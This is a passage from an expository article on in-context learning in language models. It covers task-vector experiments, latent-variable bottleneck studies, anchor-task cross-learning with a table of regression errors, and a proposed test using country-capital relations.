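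In 11 of the models, the task vectors explained 51% to 67% of the variation for familiar tasks and at most 12% for the variants. Gemma-3-4B was the exception, with 70% and 41%. Its task vectors explained 38% even for ordinary prose, so a large component common to all its hidden states probably inflates its percentages.

The researchers also fitted weights on five of the tasks, not including capitals. After one demonstration, the task with the largest weight was the right one no more often than chance, but after four it was right at least 97% of the time. An ideal learner would need fewer demonstrations, since a single English word paired with its French translation is already strong evidence of the task.

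Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour departs further from a posterior when prompts are long. As statements by one of three personas were added to the prompt, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 to 0.60 after 16 statements and 0.95 after 128. When 32 statements came from two personas, the weight followed their proportions almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.985. As with Xiong and colleagues' mixed prompts, these weights look more like mixture weights than a posterior over single personas.

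The low figures for unnatural tasks are also ambiguous. "Currency of" was not among the 12 tasks, so its hidden states might also lie outside the space of these task vectors, even though any large model has learned the relation. Showing that the gap separates learned tasks from new ones would require testing familiar relations that the researchers had left out when building the vectors. The geometry also did not correspond to accuracy on the tasks. Gemma-3-4B had the highest median accuracy, 80%, whereas Llama-3-8B showed the expected pattern with an accuracy of 8%. The study scored only the first token of each answer, which may explain some of the low scores. It did not intervene on any of the pretrained models, so it is not known whether they use these weights.

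### A task with no compact summary

The bracket language shows a limit of the approach. Each latent task is one of 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, and the training sequences scatter its characters among random symbols. A network trained on these sequences reached nearly the best possible loss, but its hidden state did not take the form of a task vector plus a token vector. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of the variation unexplained, while the full history of brackets left only about 3%.

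The same methods worked on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last ten, provided the analysis took all ten into account, so long memory alone doesn't cause the failure. With brackets, no fixed number of recent symbols is enough. A list of countries and capitals is a much easier case, because each pair is evidence about the same relation regardless of what came before.

### Forcing a model to infer the task

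If inferring the latent task is the right way to use examples, a model that has to do so should generalise better. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, using transformers trained from scratch. One network compressed the examples into a short vector, and a second received only that vector and the query. This imposes the separation that Hendel and colleagues had proposed for large models. The baseline was a standard transformer of the same size, which could compare the query with the examples directly.

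The tasks ranged from regression and classification to visual puzzles and predicting the effects of switching off genes. The two designs did about equally well on ordinary test cases, with the standard one slightly ahead. For harder tests of regression and classification, the researchers drew the queries from a range three times as wide. Both designs got much worse at regression, though the standard one held up slightly better. Both did fairly well on the harder classification tests, and on puzzles and gene experiments that combined familiar factors in new ways.

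In most cases, a simple linear readout could recover the true latent variable from the bottleneck's short vector, so the bottleneck had captured the task. Training the network explicitly to encode that variable brought almost no improvement. The weakness was in the second network. When Mittal and colleagues replaced it with the true formula, such as multiplying the inferred weights by the input, performance on the harder tests improved substantially. The exception was a nonlinear regression whose latent variable was probably too complex to infer from the examples.

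The bottleneck did make the models easier to interpret. By changing the short vector, the researchers could make a model answer as if the task were different, which they could not do with the standard transformer.

These results limit what we can expect from task vectors, but they don't contradict the double dissociation. Yan, Yang and Zhong tested new tasks with ordinary inputs, whereas the regression test here used familiar kinds of task with unusual inputs. A model can infer the right weights and still multiply badly when the numbers are large. Similarly, it can infer "capital of" correctly and still give the wrong capital for a country that rarely appears in the training data.

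### New tasks that resemble old ones

Retrieval and generalisation are harder to tell apart when training tasks are closely related. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure that compares a new task with a set of "anchor" tasks and averages the anchors' answers according to how well they fit the examples. Like retrieval, this combines answers from known tasks, but it can solve new tasks if there is always a similar anchor. It fails on a new biased die if the anchors are only three other dice, but thousands of anchor dice covering every kind of bias would include some that nearly match the new one.

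The more ways the tasks in a family vary, the more anchors it takes to cover them. For dice, which have five degrees of freedom, halving the distance between anchors takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many. If the tasks vary in fewer ways than their form allows, a model can learn to use that during training. Shi and colleagues trained one transformer on quadratic functions with 21 free coefficients and another on a hidden two-dimensional subset. They then tested both on the subset, along with a ridge regression that fitted all 21 coefficients to each prompt separately.

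| Examples in the prompt | Transformer trained on all functions | Transformer trained on the subset | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the specialised transformer had a lower mean squared error than ridge regression with 16. It had learned in training how the tasks resemble each other, so it needed the prompt only to locate the new task within the subset. The transformer trained on the wider family did worse on these tasks at every prompt length, so greater task diversity is not an advantage in itself.

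### From dice to capitals

The account of retrieval extends to named relations more easily than the account of generalisation does. A large model's training data contain many examples of "capital of" and "currency of", and a posterior over relations can assign them probabilities just as it does for dice. The weighted average also describes how a model could represent an ambiguous prompt. After "France → Paris", the hidden state would lie between the vectors for "capital of" and "largest city of", and adding "Turkey → Ankara" would move it towards "capital of".

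In the dice experiments, a model can generalise to an unknown die without any stored facts, because the die's earlier rolls are informative about its next one. By contrast, if a prompt pairs countries with the towns where an invented company has its offices, no statistic of "Japan → Osaka, Peru → Cusco" reveals the town in Kenya. A model can complete a new relation only if it can compute the answer from the query, as when it spells a word backwards, or build it from stored facts, as when it goes from a landmark to the capital of its country.

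The numerical thresholds can't be applied directly to models trained on web text, because nobody has a list of the relations in that text and their frequencies are extremely unequal. The experiments with three common tasks and many rare ones are the closest analogue, and they suggest that a large model could retrieve frequent relations such as "capital of" and still work out rare ones from the prompt. But the tasks in those experiments were drawn independently at random, whereas real relations overlap. Han and colleagues found that such overlap can keep a model from separating its tasks.

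A direct test seems feasible. An experimenter could build vectors for capital, largest city and currency in a pretrained model and check whether "Turkey → Ankara" shifts the weights on those vectors by roughly as much as Bayes' rule requires. The experimenter could then set the weights by hand to see whether the model's answer for Turkey changes between Ankara, Istanbul and lira as predicted. Yan, Yang and Zhong list such interventions on pretrained models as future work.
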